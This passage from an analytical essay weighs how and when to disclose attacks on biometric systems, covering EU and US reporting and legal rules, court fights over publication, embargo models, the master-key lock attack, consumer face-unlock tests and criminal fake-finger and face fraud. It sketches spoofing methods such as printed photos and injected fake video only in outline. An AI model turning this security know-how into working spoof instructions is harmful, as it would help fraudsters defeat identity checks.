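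According to Addleshaw Goddard, the clock starts when an initial assessment gives the manufacturer a reasonable degree of certainty. A customer's complaint or a news story can prompt this assessment. Knowing that criminals bypass identity checks is not quite the same as having reliable evidence about a flaw in a specific product, but a bank that traced a fraudulent account to a particular fake camera would have trouble arguing that it still wasn't sure.

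If the duty applies to a spoof that nobody can fix, the final report may still be due, because advice to switch off the feature could count as a protective measure and is available immediately.

From December 2027 the Act will also require manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure policy and to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years in most cases. A company that finds a flaw in a component will have to tell the component's maker. This will help kit vendors learn of flaws that app developers find, but the clause doesn't require vendors to warn their other customers. The Act doesn't set a maximum embargo.

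Banks that operate these systems have separate reporting duties. If a fraudster used a fake face to read a customer's records, the bank might have to report a personal data breach within 72 hours under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU's financial resilience law, DORA, requires banks to file a first report on a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

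The EU's AI Act comes closer to describing the technical problem, since it requires high-risk AI systems to resist inputs designed to make a model err. But that requirement doesn't apply yet, and the Act's list of high-risk biometric uses excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be.

### Separate rules for car makers

The Cyber Resilience Act, with its 24-hour reporting deadline, excludes road vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle approval rules. Car makers instead follow UN Regulation No. 155, which has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. It requires them to monitor attacks and vulnerabilities, respond to them, and report the results to the approval authority at least once a year.

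The regulation also may not cover a sticker on a stop sign. It concerns cyber threats to a vehicle's electrical and electronic components, and someone who alters the sign never touches the car. But the sticker works only because of how the car's software processes the image. A car maker that received a report about such an attack could plausibly argue either way.

American safety law applies whether or not there was an attacker. A manufacturer that determines that its cars have a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days, then notify owners and offer a remedy. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep through its internet connection. A recall informs owners far more directly than an entry in a vulnerability catalogue. But the five days start only when the manufacturer decides there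 is a defect, and it could argue that a camera that reads unaltered signs correctly isn't defective.

### What protects the finder?

The main American computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. Pressing a rubber finger onto one's own phone carries little risk under the Act, but sending a fake selfie to a bank's live server involves using the bank's computer. Opening an account there in a false name may also be fraud. A 2022 Justice Department policy tells federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but it doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing.

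Copyright law matters when research involves taking software apart, but it has little bearing on a test that only involves holding a photograph up to a phone. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, including the software in a sensor. An exemption allows this for good-faith security research, for example on a device the researcher lawfully acquired, but it has to be renewed every three years. Petitions for the 2027–2030 term were due on 24 August 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

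Legal protection for people who test systems without permission varies across Europe. Since 2023, Belgium has had a safe harbour for those who have no fraudulent intent, do no more than necessary and report promptly to the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre. They may not publish without the centre's consent, so they give up the threat of publication that Schneier thought made vendors act. In the Netherlands, prosecutors consider whether the research served the public interest and was proportionate, and whether a less intrusive method was available.

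The Cyber Resilience Act gives finders limited protection. Anyone may voluntarily report a vulnerability to a CSIRT or ENISA, which must keep the information confidential. The report itself can't increase the finder's liability, but the finder could still be liable for the testing that came before it. The preamble only encourages EU countries to adopt guidelines against prosecuting finders for such testing and to exempt them from civil liability. *Hunting for Vulnerabilities*, an article in the Journal of Cybersecurity that *Policy Pulse* cites, argues that EU law lacks explicit protection for researchers.

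A realistic fake used in biometric research may copy a real person, which adds a complication that software research usually avoids. The GDPR gives special protection to biometric data used to identify someone, and researchers will often need that person's explicit consent. A photograph counts as biometric data only once software processes it to identify somebody, as a spoof test does. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans, and lets people sue companies that don't for $1,000 or more.

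A researcher can avoid most of these problems by copying the biometrics of a willing colleague. In 2008, the Chaos Computer Club instead published a fingerprint of Wolfgang Schäuble, then Germany's interior minister, in its magazine without his consent, to protest against biometric passports.

### Two court fights over publication

In 2008 researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands worked out the secret cipher in the Mifare Classic, a chip NXP made for travel cards and building passes. They could copy cards, and no software update could repair the chips already issued. The university told the Dutch government and NXP about the flaw in March and planned to publish a paper in October. NXP asked a court in Arnhem to block publication.

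On 18 July 2008, the court refused to block publication. It held that freedom of expression protected the paper, and that any damage would come mainly from NXP having sold a flawed chip. The researchers published in October as planned. The seven months' notice gave operators time to add guards or other checks, but far too little to replace every card.

Volkswagen initially won a similar dispute in England. Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and two colleagues at Radboud had found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a chip that stops a car from starting without its proper key. They told the chip's maker of the weaknesses about nine months before they planned to present their paper in August 2013. Volkswagen apparently heard much later, even though its customers' cars were at risk of theft. It offered to accept a version without the most sensitive details, but the researchers refused.

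On 25 June 2013 the High Court granted a temporary injunction against publication. The judge recognised the value of academic freedom but thought the paper would make car theft easier. The source of the chip's secret algorithm also counted against the researchers. They had obtained it from third-party software sold on the internet, and the judge thought it had probably reached that software through a breach of confidence. The case never went to a full trial, and after negotiations the paper appeared in August 2015 with one sentence removed.

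Both rulings were preliminary, and later EU trade-secret law expressly allows people to take apart a product they have lawfully acquired, unless they have validly agreed not to. A researcher who makes a mask or casts a finger is in a better position than Garcia was, because neither method uses confidential information. A researcher who attacks a biometric system using leaked source code could face the same objection he did.

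## How long should an embargo last when the flaw cannot be patched?

The Dutch university that broke the Mifare Classic chip gave seven months' notice, enough for operators to post guards but not to replace every card. Many attacks on biometric systems leave operators in the same position. The usual deadlines of 30 to 90 days allow time to write and install a patch, so a finder whose attack can't be patched needs another basis for deciding how long the embargo should last.

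### How many devices are still exposed?

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how much difference a patch makes. Let u(t) be the share of affected devices still exposed t days after the finder's report. For software, suppose the vendor ships a patch on day 60 and the exposed share then halves every 10 days. By day 90 it has halved three times, so one eighth of the devices are still exposed.

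For hardware, suppose that owners can only get rid of the flaw by replacing the device, and that devices last four years (1,460 days) on average. If owners replace them at a steady rate, then

u(t) = exp(−t/1460)

This gives 98% after 30 days and 94% after 90. It would take more than eight years to get down to one eighth.

Software patching is slower in practice than these numbers imply. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK* that the median fix for reports handled by the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days, took between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. They also cite a measurement in which silent updates took 27 days to reach half of 8.4 million vulnerable machines. If the exposed share halved every 27 days instead of every 10, 46% of the devices would still be exposed on day 90. Even so, waiting would have protected about half of the owners, compared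 with 6% for the hardware flaw.

The hardware numbers are probably optimistic too, because they are based on the assumption that every replacement resists the attack. Someone who replaces a phone that a photograph can unlock may well buy another with the same problem.

### How soon will someone else find the attack?

If other people rediscover the attack at a constant rate r per day, the chance that somebody else has it by day t is 1 − exp(−rt). If r is 0.02 for an easy, obvious spoof, such as holding up a photograph, rediscovery takes 50 days on average. If r is 0.0002 for a difficult one, such as a wax hand that takes a month of trial and error, it takes almost 14 years on average.

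| Days since the report | Hardware still exposed | Someone else has the cheap spoof | Someone else has the expensive spoof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 98% | 45% | 0.6% |
| 90 | 94% | 83% | 1.8% |
| 365 | 78% | Over 99% | 7% |

If the embargo lasts 90 days instead of 30, the expensive spoof would, on average, stay secret for 59 of the 60 extra days. The cheap spoof would stay secret for only 19, and for the other 41 somebody else would have the attack while the owners still knew nothing about it.

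The same model gives a rough stopping rule. Let h be the harm that publication does each day if nobody else has the attack, and let w be the good that a warning does each day. Waiting another day is worthwhile only while h × exp(−rt) is greater than w, so the embargo should end on day ln(h/w)/r. If h is twice w, the embargo should end after 35 days for the cheap spoof and after about nine and a half years for the expensive one. If w is greater than h, the finder should publish immediately.

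The exposed share u(t) doesn't appear in this rule because the harm and the good both grow with the number of exposed devices. A patch matters because it makes a warning more useful by giving owners something to install. Without a patch, a warning is about as useful on day 90 as on day 1, unless somebody has prepared another defence during the embargo.

The figure of nine and a half years is only illustrative, because the rate r is a guess and estimates vary a lot even for software. Lbath and colleagues cite an older figure of 5.7% a year for flaws that their finders kept private. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reports that other people rediscovered 12.7% of the flaws in its data, and 21.9% of the Android flaws from 2016 and 2017. For Android and Chrome, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. Assuming a constant rate is therefore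 also wrong, and an attack that nobody else has reported after a month probably has a lower risk of rediscovery than the model implies.

Software rediscovery has probably become more common since then. According to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks in October 2026, and attackers began trying to exploit it before the embargo ended. AI tools that search code may well find injection attacks too. But they can't make physical spoofs such as wax hands, so the main argument for the recent cuts in software deadlines is much weaker for those attacks.

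The difficulty of finding an attack isn't a perfect guide to r either. Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks on computer processors, took deep knowledge of chip design to discover, yet SlashGear's *Google Reveals CPU Security Flaw Meltdown And Spectre Details* reported that researchers at Google and elsewhere had found them independently.

### What can an embargo buy without a patch?

Suppose an operator can require a PIN alongside the face check on 80% of the affected phones, and does so on day 14. On day 30 the exposed share is 20% of 98%, or 19.6%. By day 90 it has fallen by less than one more percentage point. A 30-day embargo therefore provides nearly all the benefit of a 90-day one, and the finder can work this out in advance by asking the operator what it plans to do and when.

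A bank can often require a PIN or switch off fingerprint login quickly by changing a setting on its own servers, as several did within days of the Galaxy S10 story. A stricter threshold takes longer, because somebody has to test how many genuine users it would reject. An airport that wants an officer beside every gate also needs time to find the staff. Testing and staffing are both good reasons to delay publication for a few weeks, provided that the operator has started the work.

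Switching off a vulnerable feature can also slow a system too much. Google's engineers tested this approach on Reptar, a flaw in Intel processors, using a setting that disabled the affected feature. The setting worked, but they rejected it because it made the machines too slow. Intel then supplied an update to the processor's internal code.

New purchasing rules are a poor reason to delay publication, because they don't protect devices already in use and buyers can't ask for a better sensor until they know what is wrong with the current one. A public warning is the only protective measure that an embargo always delays.

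There is little evidence about how well these measures work. Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 defences and rated it weak for isolating unpatchable systems, because government guidance recommends isolation but nobody has measured its effect. This is a reason to be cautious about long embargoes meant to allow time for such measures, though requiring a PIN does stop someone who has only a photograph.

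### When do finders give extra time?

Google Project Zero has occasionally extended its disclosure deadline for hardware flaws. By July 2025, it had granted extensions in 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest was for Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that let a malicious program read passwords and other data from memory it should not have been able to reach. That embargo lasted 216 days.

If processors last four years on average, 86% of the affected ones would still have been in use when the embargo ended. The embargo was useful because companies spent the time changing the software that runs on the chips. *Today's CPU vulnerability* (Linton and Parseghian, 2018) explained that no single fix covered all three variants of the attack, but that Google had already protected many of its products. Linton and Parseghian published on 3 January 2018, six days before the agreed date, because press reports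 and speculation had made the secret hard to keep.

Project Zero resisted setting a longer standard deadline for hardware, arguing that hardware makers could respond in reasonable time and that its deadlines had led them to invest more in security. According to Help Net Security, Project Zero's November 2026 policy asks every vendor to plan for the imminent disclosure of a serious bug, including with fixes other than patches. Some vendors have begun to do this, for example by temporarily disabling part of a program.

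Anthropic's exceptions are broader. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), Anthropic will work out a timeline with the vendor for flaws in critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to deploy. It will do the same for flaws that can be closed only by changing a specification, such as the documents that define internet protocols. Thirty days would be too short for a protocol change, because many companies must agree to it and then update their products. Anthropic may also extend its usual 30-day wait between a patch and the full technical details if the patch is unusually complicated to deploy or affects unusually many systems.

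Both organisations give extra time to anyone working on a remedy. A phone maker with no plan to change its face unlock can't claim extra time on that ground, however long its phones will stay in use. If slow replacement of devices justified an extension, the worst hardware flaws would stay under embargo for many years.

### Should some attacks stay secret for good?

There is a serious argument for an embargo that never ends. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, imagine researchers who find a flaw in a medical implant whose maker has gone out of business. Nobody can update the device, and doctors are still giving it to new patients. They assume that nobody will ever exploit the flaw and that publication would teach the field nothing new. Some patients who heard about the flaw might refuse the implant or have it removed, and lose the ten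 years of life it would have given them.

The researchers should say nothing if only the consequences matter, but they should tell patients about the flaw if patients have a right to decide what goes into their own bodies. Kohno and colleagues don't choose between these views. They rule out the compromise of telling only the relevant doctors by assuming that anything told to all of them would eventually leak.

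The case for silence depends on those assumptions, which hold for few biometric attacks. The chance that a thief will use a spoof is not zero, and an owner who stops using a fingerprint reader loses some convenience rather than ten years of life. Silence also doesn't help future buyers, who could have chosen another product without harming their health. A finder could still reasonably keep quiet about an expensive attack on a reader that a hospital is due to replace next month.

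*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024), a set of recommendations for academic conferences, asks authors to give vendors and other affected parties enough time for a remedy before publication. It asks authors who think disclosure would do more harm to explain why and describe what else they are doing to reduce the harm.

### The locksmiths' secret

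Locksmiths tried something close to a permanent embargo. Many office buildings and dormitories use master-keyed locks, in which each door has its own key and a master key opens them all. In 2002 the cryptographer Matt Blaze, of AT&T Labs, worked out that anyone with access to one lock and its ordinary key could make the master key with a metal file and fewer than ten blank keys, leaving no trace. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-keyed system.

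A cryptography archive received Blaze's *Cryptology and Physical Security* (2002) on 23 October 2002, three months before the story reached the newspapers. During those months, Blaze circulated the details to the lock industry, police and security specialists. He explained in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (2003) that the details had begun to spread in the "underground world", so he thought a public warning would now do more good than harm. AT&T also sent an alert to police forces across the United States. Schwartz reported in the New York Times article *Master Key Copying Revealed* (2003) that someone had leaked the paper onto the internet.

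Blaze (2003) recalled in *Keep it secret, stupid!* that locksmiths were furious about his publishing an attack on locks. Most of their letters said he was a moron because everyone already knew about the attack, and also irresponsible because it was too dangerous to publish. He thought these complaints contradicted each other.

Publication can make matters worse when a trade knows something that most burglars don't, but many people shared the locksmiths' secret. Lloyd Seliber, who trained locksmiths for the lock maker Schlage, told the Associated Press, in *Now everybody knows* (2003), that about 20,000 people a year learned the technique from lock companies, the military and the police. If only one in 10,000 of them misused it or passed it on, there would be two new leaks every year. Most building managers, meanwhile, didn't know about the technique, and the locks expert Marc Weber Tobias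 told Schwartz that it was new to security managers.

The trade's better objection was that the attack didn't matter much. Seliber told Windle, in *Key Control Gains New Urgency*, that managers should worry more about somebody copying a master key. Sassaman (2003), in a reply titled *Master Key Copying Revealed*, wrote that the lock is rarely the easiest way in. He had once used a coat hanger, a credit card and a penknife to get into a company building that had a hand scanner and good locks. He also reported a common view in the trade that customers are not the best judges of the threats they face, and that it is wrong to push expensive locks on people who don't need them.

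Sassaman was answering David Wagner, who had argued that the paper would help users judge their own security and choose better defences. Wagner has the stronger position on whether to tell users, because they can decide whether the flaw matters only if they know about it. Locksmiths also sometimes found it useful to tell customers. In *Re: Master Key Copying Revealed*, Darlington (2003), a former locksmith, remembered working out a hotel's master key with colleagues during a trade convention, and said that explaining such a weakness to hotel managers could win a contract to replace the locks.

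Blaze wrote that some locks resisted the attack but had sold poorly for fifty years because secrecy kept customers from knowing why they might want them. Seliber's experience suggests that ignorance was only part of the reason. Schlage recommended locks with harder-to-obtain blanks, which added 1% or 2% to the cost of each door, but few institutions wanted to spend the money, and builders often had instructions to choose something cheaper. But a customer who hears that a better lock is available may not realise that any tenant could make a key to the whole building. Tobias took the attack seriously, yet still expected most owners not to change their locks.

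Owners who wanted to act could do so without replacing everything. Blaze suggested separate master systems for different floors or departments, so that one forged key would open fewer doors. The locksmiths' association gave Windle similar advice and also recommended keeping outside doors off the master system. Owners could have followed this advice decades earlier, even if nobody had published the full method.

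### Publishing the effect without the recipe

Blaze's fact sheet shows what such a partial release might look like. It explains which locks are at risk, what an attacker needs and what owners can do, but not how to work out the shape of the master key. A building manager needs little more than that. But the sheet also linked to the full paper, so Blaze didn't withhold the method.

Blaze had a good reason to publish the recipe, because without it the public would have had to choose between his word and the lock companies'. Some of the angry letters said that the attack couldn't possibly work, and an expert at the lock company Medeco told Windle that it required specialist knowledge and was "not that easy". Tobias had already tested this by giving the instructions and materials to a 15-year-old, who made a working master key in 15 minutes.

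A finder can get some of the same benefit by giving the recipe to a few independent people who test the attack and publish their results. Tobias offered his video of the lock attack only to qualified security professionals. Sharing the recipe with testers works best if they have no business with the vendor, and it is as likely to leak as any other shared secret.

Partial release also speeds up rediscovery, because attackers learn that there is something to find. Suppose announcing the wax-hand attack made rediscovery ten times faster, raising r from 0.0002 to 0.002. The average wait would still be 500 days, and the owners would be warned from the start. When the spoof is just holding up a photograph, describing the effect reveals the method, so there is nothing useful to withhold.

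Even the expensive attack will probably not stay secret until the devices are retired. If devices last four years on average, half are still in use after about 1,012 days. By then, at the faster rate, there is an 87% chance that somebody else has worked out the attack.

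## Does publishing cheap, repeatable attacks do more harm or more good?

Other people will probably work out even a difficult spoof before owners replace the last vulnerable device, so publication mostly changes who knows about the attack in the meantime. If the attack is cheap, such as using a photograph to unlock a phone, publication warns owners, who can then turn off face unlock. It also informs flatmates, jealous partners and thieves who had never thought of trying a photograph.

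### The case for publishing

Owners have almost no way to discover the weakness themselves. Axworthy wrote in *Face recognition on new phones easily spoofed with a printed photo* (Which?, 2023) that people are unlikely to notice when somebody unlocks their phone with a photo. Once owners know about the weakness, they can easily avoid it, because face recognition was optional on all the phones that failed the test and each offered another way to lock the screen.

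Buyers can't judge the risk from the price. Which?'s *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo*, the press release from the same investigation, lists both a £90 Motorola and one that launched at £950 among the failures. The testers printed photographs that weren't particularly high-resolution on plain paper with an office printer. In 2026 the Dutch consumers' association, the Consumentenbond, got the same result with a €1,300 Oppo phone and a €1,250 Samsung, according to TechCentral.ie.

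Publication also helps the people who build defences, because they need fakes to train and test liveness detectors. The organisers of the LivDet competitions have shared more than 100,000 images of live and fake samples, and Schuckers counts over 400 requests for them from more than 40 countries. A vendor's own tests can miss weaknesses. When Which? told HMD Global, the maker of Nokia phones, that photographs unlocked two of its models, the company replied that its tests with printed pictures had shown no problem. Nobody can tell which side made the mistake without details of how each tested.

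Supporters of publication also expect it to pressure vendors, as Schneier argued for software. The consumer groups' years of phone tests offer a rough check on that claim.

### The case against

Someone who needs a month and a modified camera to copy a hand must have a strong reason to target its owner. Unlocking a phone with a printed photograph takes much less effort. The people best placed to do this live or work with the victim, because they already have a picture and many chances to pick up the phone. Professional thieves probably knew the trick already, but a suspicious partner may learn it from news coverage.

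A published attack can also work on products the finder never tested. Publishing how to make a mask that fools one company's face check may expose the customers of its competitors, who have had no warning and may not realise that the findings apply to them.

Victims also cannot replace the faces that attackers copy. In De Telegraaf's *Alarm om nieuwe criminele truc met deepfake* (2024), the legal scholar Ot van Daalen pointed out that nobody can avoid the risk, because pictures of people's faces are all over the internet and street cameras film them too.

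This is a strong reason not to publish anyone's fingerprint or face data, but a weaker reason to keep a method secret, since the faces were already public before the finder published anything. If someone with a photograph of a user can defeat a system, its users need to know, because they can't take their photographs back.

The objection that warnings don't reach everyone is harder to answer. Ransbotham and Mitra, writing for the LSE, note that weaker, poorer or less sophisticated people may be harmed more by disclosure. Most of the phones that failed the 2023 Which? tests were cheap or mid-range. A thief who reads the article once can keep using the attack, and the owners of these phones may be less likely than the owners of expensive phones to read a consumer magazine.

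### When does publication help attackers more?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to compare these effects. Publication helps attackers only if they wouldn't have got the knowledge anyway and are able to use it. The same is true for defenders, but they also need a fix. The benefit to defenders therefore depends on how many more people would work on a fix after publication, whether an effective one is possible, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it.

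Publishing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, since vendors can usually write a patch and send it out cheaply. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that this holds for AI research. One of their examples from outside computing is Blaze's attack on master-keyed locks, where the full remedy was to replace the locks.

Applied to biometrics, their factors lead to different conclusions about a printed photograph and a mask built to beat a particular system.

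| Factor | Printed photograph | Purpose-built mask |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have the knowledge anyway? | Almost certainly | They would have the idea, but often not a recipe that works |
| Can attackers use it? | Anyone with a printer can | Only people with some skill, money and time |
| Can defenders use it? | Owners can, the same day | Mainly vendors, laboratories and operators |
| Would publication bring in more people to work on a fix? | Few, because makers already know how to stop photographs | Possibly many, because each new mask is a new problem |
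| Is there an effective fix? | Yes, in new phones; on old ones, a PIN | Partly, since a better detector may still miss the next mask |
| What does it cost to spread the fix? | Nothing per phone, but every owner has to act | Software updates, staff or new sensors |

The first row matters most for the photograph. ZDNet's *Facial recognition doesn't work as intended on 42 of 110 tested smartphones* observed that a printed photo is the first thing ordinary users, professional testers and attackers would try. The only new information in a consumer group's report is therefore which models fail. Publishing that list helps buyers much more than thieves, because a thief can test a stolen phone in ten seconds, while a shopper comparing 30 models online can't test any of them.

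For people who already own the phone, the balance is closer. Suppose publication multiplies the number of attempts by m, and a share f of owners respond by turning face unlock off. If attackers don't know who has done so, the number of successful attacks changes by a factor of

m × (1 − f)

Publication reduces successful attacks only if the factor by which attempts increase, multiplied by the share of owners who remain vulnerable, is below 1. If one owner in ten responds and is no longer vulnerable, attempts can rise by up to 11% before publication does net harm to existing owners. A rise that large seems unlikely from another article about a trick that the press has covered for years, but the earliest articles may well have caused a larger one.

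If a full recipe for a mask made attempts five times as common, four fifths of the exposed owners would have to respond to offset the increase, and that many phone owners won't respond. But at border gates, a handful of airports could protect every traveller by posting officers beside the gates. Publishing the same recipe could therefore be reckless for a popular phone but acceptable for a system with few operators, provided that those operators had acted first.

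### Do phone makers respond to bad publicity?

Two consumer groups, Consumentenbond and Which?, have for years published tests of whether a photo can unlock a phone. *A photo still enough to defeat face unlock of many phones* (Young, 2019) covers a Consumentenbond test in which a photo unlocked 42 of 110 phones. *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* (Speight) gives the latest Which? results.

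| Tests | Phones tested | Phones fooled | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumentenbond, published January 2019 | 110 | 42 | 38% |
| Which?, August 2022 to 2023 | 48 | 19 | 40% |
| Consumentenbond, about 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | 43% |
| Which?, 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | 53% |
| Which?, 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | 72% |
| Which?, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | 63% |
| Which?, all tests from October 2022 to early 2026 | 208 | 133 | 64% |
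| Consumentenbond, tested since June 2023 and still on sale in July 2026 | 133 | 92 | 69% |

(The number 133 appears twice by coincidence. It is the number of phones that Which? fooled, and the number that the Consumentenbond tested.)

These rates rose, and the 2025 figure from Which? is still higher than the 2023 figure, so publicity doesn't seem to make phones reliably safer. But that doesn't prove publicity failed, because nobody knows what the rates would have been without it. Makers might have put an even weaker face unlock on even more phones.

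The results also depend on the phones that Which? picked, as Speight acknowledges. Which? tested about 60 a year over the whole period, so swapping five or six for different ones could account for the entire fall from 72% to 63%.

Changes in the market matter too. The Register's *Full frontal vulnerability* (2019) reported that nine of the 110 phones in the 2019 Dutch test were iPhones, all of which passed. Removing them raises the failure rate only from 38% to 42%, so a shortage of iPhones in the later sample can't explain a rise to 69%. A change in the mix of Android phones might explain it. Motorola, Oppo and Redmi accounted for 53 of the 92 Dutch failures in 2026, and buying more phones from those brands for testing would raise the rate even if no maker had changed anything.

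The definition of a failure causes a smaller problem. Young describes six more phones in the 2019 test that a photograph unlocked unless the owner had chosen a stricter setting. Counting them as failures would raise the rate from 38% to 44%.

The Dutch and British results probably overlap, so it is safer to treat them as one body of evidence than as independent confirmation of each other. ZDNet wrote that the Consumentenbond ran its 2019 test with "international partners", and it and the British group both belong to International Consumer Research & Testing, through which consumer organisations share the cost of product tests. In 2026 both groups also listed the OnePlus 15 and models from Samsung's S25 range among the phones that failed. Neither group states how many results they share.

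The makers' behaviour is more informative than the rates. Xiaomi had seven phones on the first Which? list, more than any other brand, and did not reply to the group's questions. Between 2023 and 2025 it warned users about the photo problem on 26 vulnerable handsets, and Samsung did so on nine. But since October 2022, Motorola and OnePlus have released 27 models that failed the test, without giving what Which? considers an adequate warning. OnePlus disagrees, because its users must read a statement about the risks before turning the feature on.

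Which? may have encouraged warnings more than repairs. It withholds its "Best Buy" and "Great Value" labels from phones that a photograph can fool and that also don't warn the user properly. A maker can therefore become eligible again by adding a proper on-screen warning, which costs far less than a depth sensor. Sandra Molenaar, the Consumentenbond's director, goes further and wants phones to have good face recognition or none.

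Samsung made the clearest repair. Its Galaxy S26 series passed the latest Which? test, after the S25 range had failed. It is unclear whether bad reviews contributed. Google had shown with the Pixel 8 that an ordinary flat camera could reach Android's strongest biometric class, so Samsung may simply have been catching up.

Other makers have mostly kept to their position that face unlock is a convenience. Motorola gave Which? almost the same answer in 2023 as in 2026. Honor has become more open. In 2023 it said its phones usually had a fingerprint reader as well, but by 2026 it admitted that photos, videos and silicone masks could trick its 2D camera systems.

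Banks have done more to limit the damage. Axworthy found 12 banks and building societies whose apps accepted face recognition only on iPhones, and others that required one of Android's stronger biometric classes. By April 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Many smartphones don't detect face biometrics spoofs or properly warn consumers*, banking apps and digital wallets no longer accepted flat-camera face unlock on Android as secure. Speight says this of "most" UK banking apps, which is probably more accurate. But many of these restrictions already existed when Which? first asked about them, so its publicity can't have caused those.

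On this evidence, publicity has probably produced more warnings and some embarrassment. There is little sign that it has made many phones safer.

### What do studies of software disclosure show?

The evidence that disclosure pressures vendors is better in software, though most of it is old. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after public disclosure. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance each day of patching a secret flaw, disclosure would cut the typical wait from about 69 days to about 27.

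That result supports Schneier's view, but it measures how fast vendors release patches they can write. It can't show whether a phone maker will add a sensor to next year's model.

The evidence from studies of attacks is more mixed. Nandkumar, Arora and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that patched flaws attracted more attacks on average than either secret flaws or published flaws without a patch. Patching reduced attacks on flaws that were already known but caused a spike in attacks on previously unknown ones, presumably because attackers could use the patch to find the flaw. Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and then fell quickly.

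The fall after publication may not carry over to spoofs. Software users who hear about a flaw can often block it before a patch arrives, or their security staff may do it for them, but a phone owner has no such staff.

A later study with much more data, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015), compared flaws that finders had disclosed fully with flaws that they had first reported privately. It used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and spread to more firms, but the attacks also ended sooner, so the total number was about the same.

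Ransbotham and Mitra think that attackers gave up earlier because defenders had installed countermeasures earlier. If so, the result counts against publishing unpatchable spoofs. Attacks would still start sooner, but attackers would have much less reason to give up sooner without a countermeasure that spreads through the population. Even for software, the study's evidence is limited, because an alert records an attempt rather than a successful break-in, and finders don't decide at random which flaws to disclose fully.

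Full disclosure also had a greater effect when many other flaws came out at the same time. This suggests that attackers take advantage of overworked defenders, which is a reason not to publish an attack on a bank's face check while the bank's staff are already dealing with something else.

The most alarming figure is the increase in attacks reported in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013). The study searched data from 11 million computers for malicious files that exploited known flaws, and found 18 flaws from 2008 to 2011 for which such files had appeared before the flaw became public. Once these flaws were public, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

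The same data also show that secrecy can work badly. Attackers had used these flaws for an average of 312 days before anybody disclosed them, and nobody had previously known about the early attacks on 11 of the 18. However, the early attacks on 15 of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers each. Disclosure seems to have let many more people use attacks that only a few had been using. Bilge and Dumitras had no comparison group, and they looked only at flaws that criminals had already found useful, so the typical increase after disclosure is probably much smaller than the one they measured.

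A physical spoof is unlikely to spread on that scale, because somebody has to hold a photograph in front of each phone, while one criminal can send a malicious file to a million computers. Injection attacks on remote identity checks are closer to malicious files, because a seller can copy a fake-camera program for any number of customers.

All these studies describe a time when attackers exploited flaws more slowly. Researchers at Google measure how long after a patch attackers start to exploit a flaw. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* puts it at about minus seven days, so exploitation now begins about a week before the patch on average. Private reporting can no longer give defenders the head start it gave them in 2015, at least for the flaws that attackers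 want most.

### Have criminals copied published spoofs?

Criminals do use fake biometrics. Schuckers lists four press stories from 2005 to 2018 as "actual fraud, not just hacker demos", and the dates of three match well-known cases. In 2005, Malaysian car thieves cut off the end of a man's finger to start his Mercedes, which had a fingerprint lock. In early 2009, Japanese newspapers reported that a South Korean woman who had been deported from Japan had returned by wearing tape on her fingers at an airport fingerprint check. In March 2013, Brazilian police arrested a doctor carrying six silicone fingers, which she allegedly used to clock in for absent colleagues.

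The car thieves didn't need a research paper. The silicone fingers resemble what Matsumoto described in 2002, but it is unclear where the Brazilian doctor or her colleagues got the idea. Attendance fraud is also easier than theft, because the fraudster usually copies the fingerprints of people who are willing to help.

The largest cases come from India, where people can withdraw money from a bank account with a fingerprint and their Aadhaar (national identity) number. In 2018, police in the state of Telangana accused a SIM card dealer of copying fingerprints from property documents on a government website and using them to activate about 6,000 SIM cards. Over the next few years, police in several states reported gangs that used similar copies to empty bank accounts.

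These crimes weaken the objection Vance Bjorn of Digital Persona made in 2002, that a fake finger steals one person's fingerprint at a time. That was true until a government put thousands of fingerprints online. By then, the recipe for an artificial finger had been public for 16 years. The supply of fingerprints made fraud possible on this scale, and hiding the prints on the documents protected people better than hiding the recipe would have. The agency that runs Aadhaar introduced new software to detect fake fingers in 2023, after years of fraud and long after the research.

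Criminals have also beaten face checks. In 2021 Chinese prosecutors described two men who had bought photographs and personal details, animated the faces and used modified phones to feed the videos into the Shanghai tax system's identity check. The men had issued false invoices worth about 500 million yuan. An American fraudster wore wigs in the photographs on fake driving licences and in the matching selfies. De Telegraaf reported in 2024 that hackers were looking for wealthy victims, mainly in Asia, whose faces they could copy to get into the victims' bank accounts, and that the Dutch bank ING was taking precautions.

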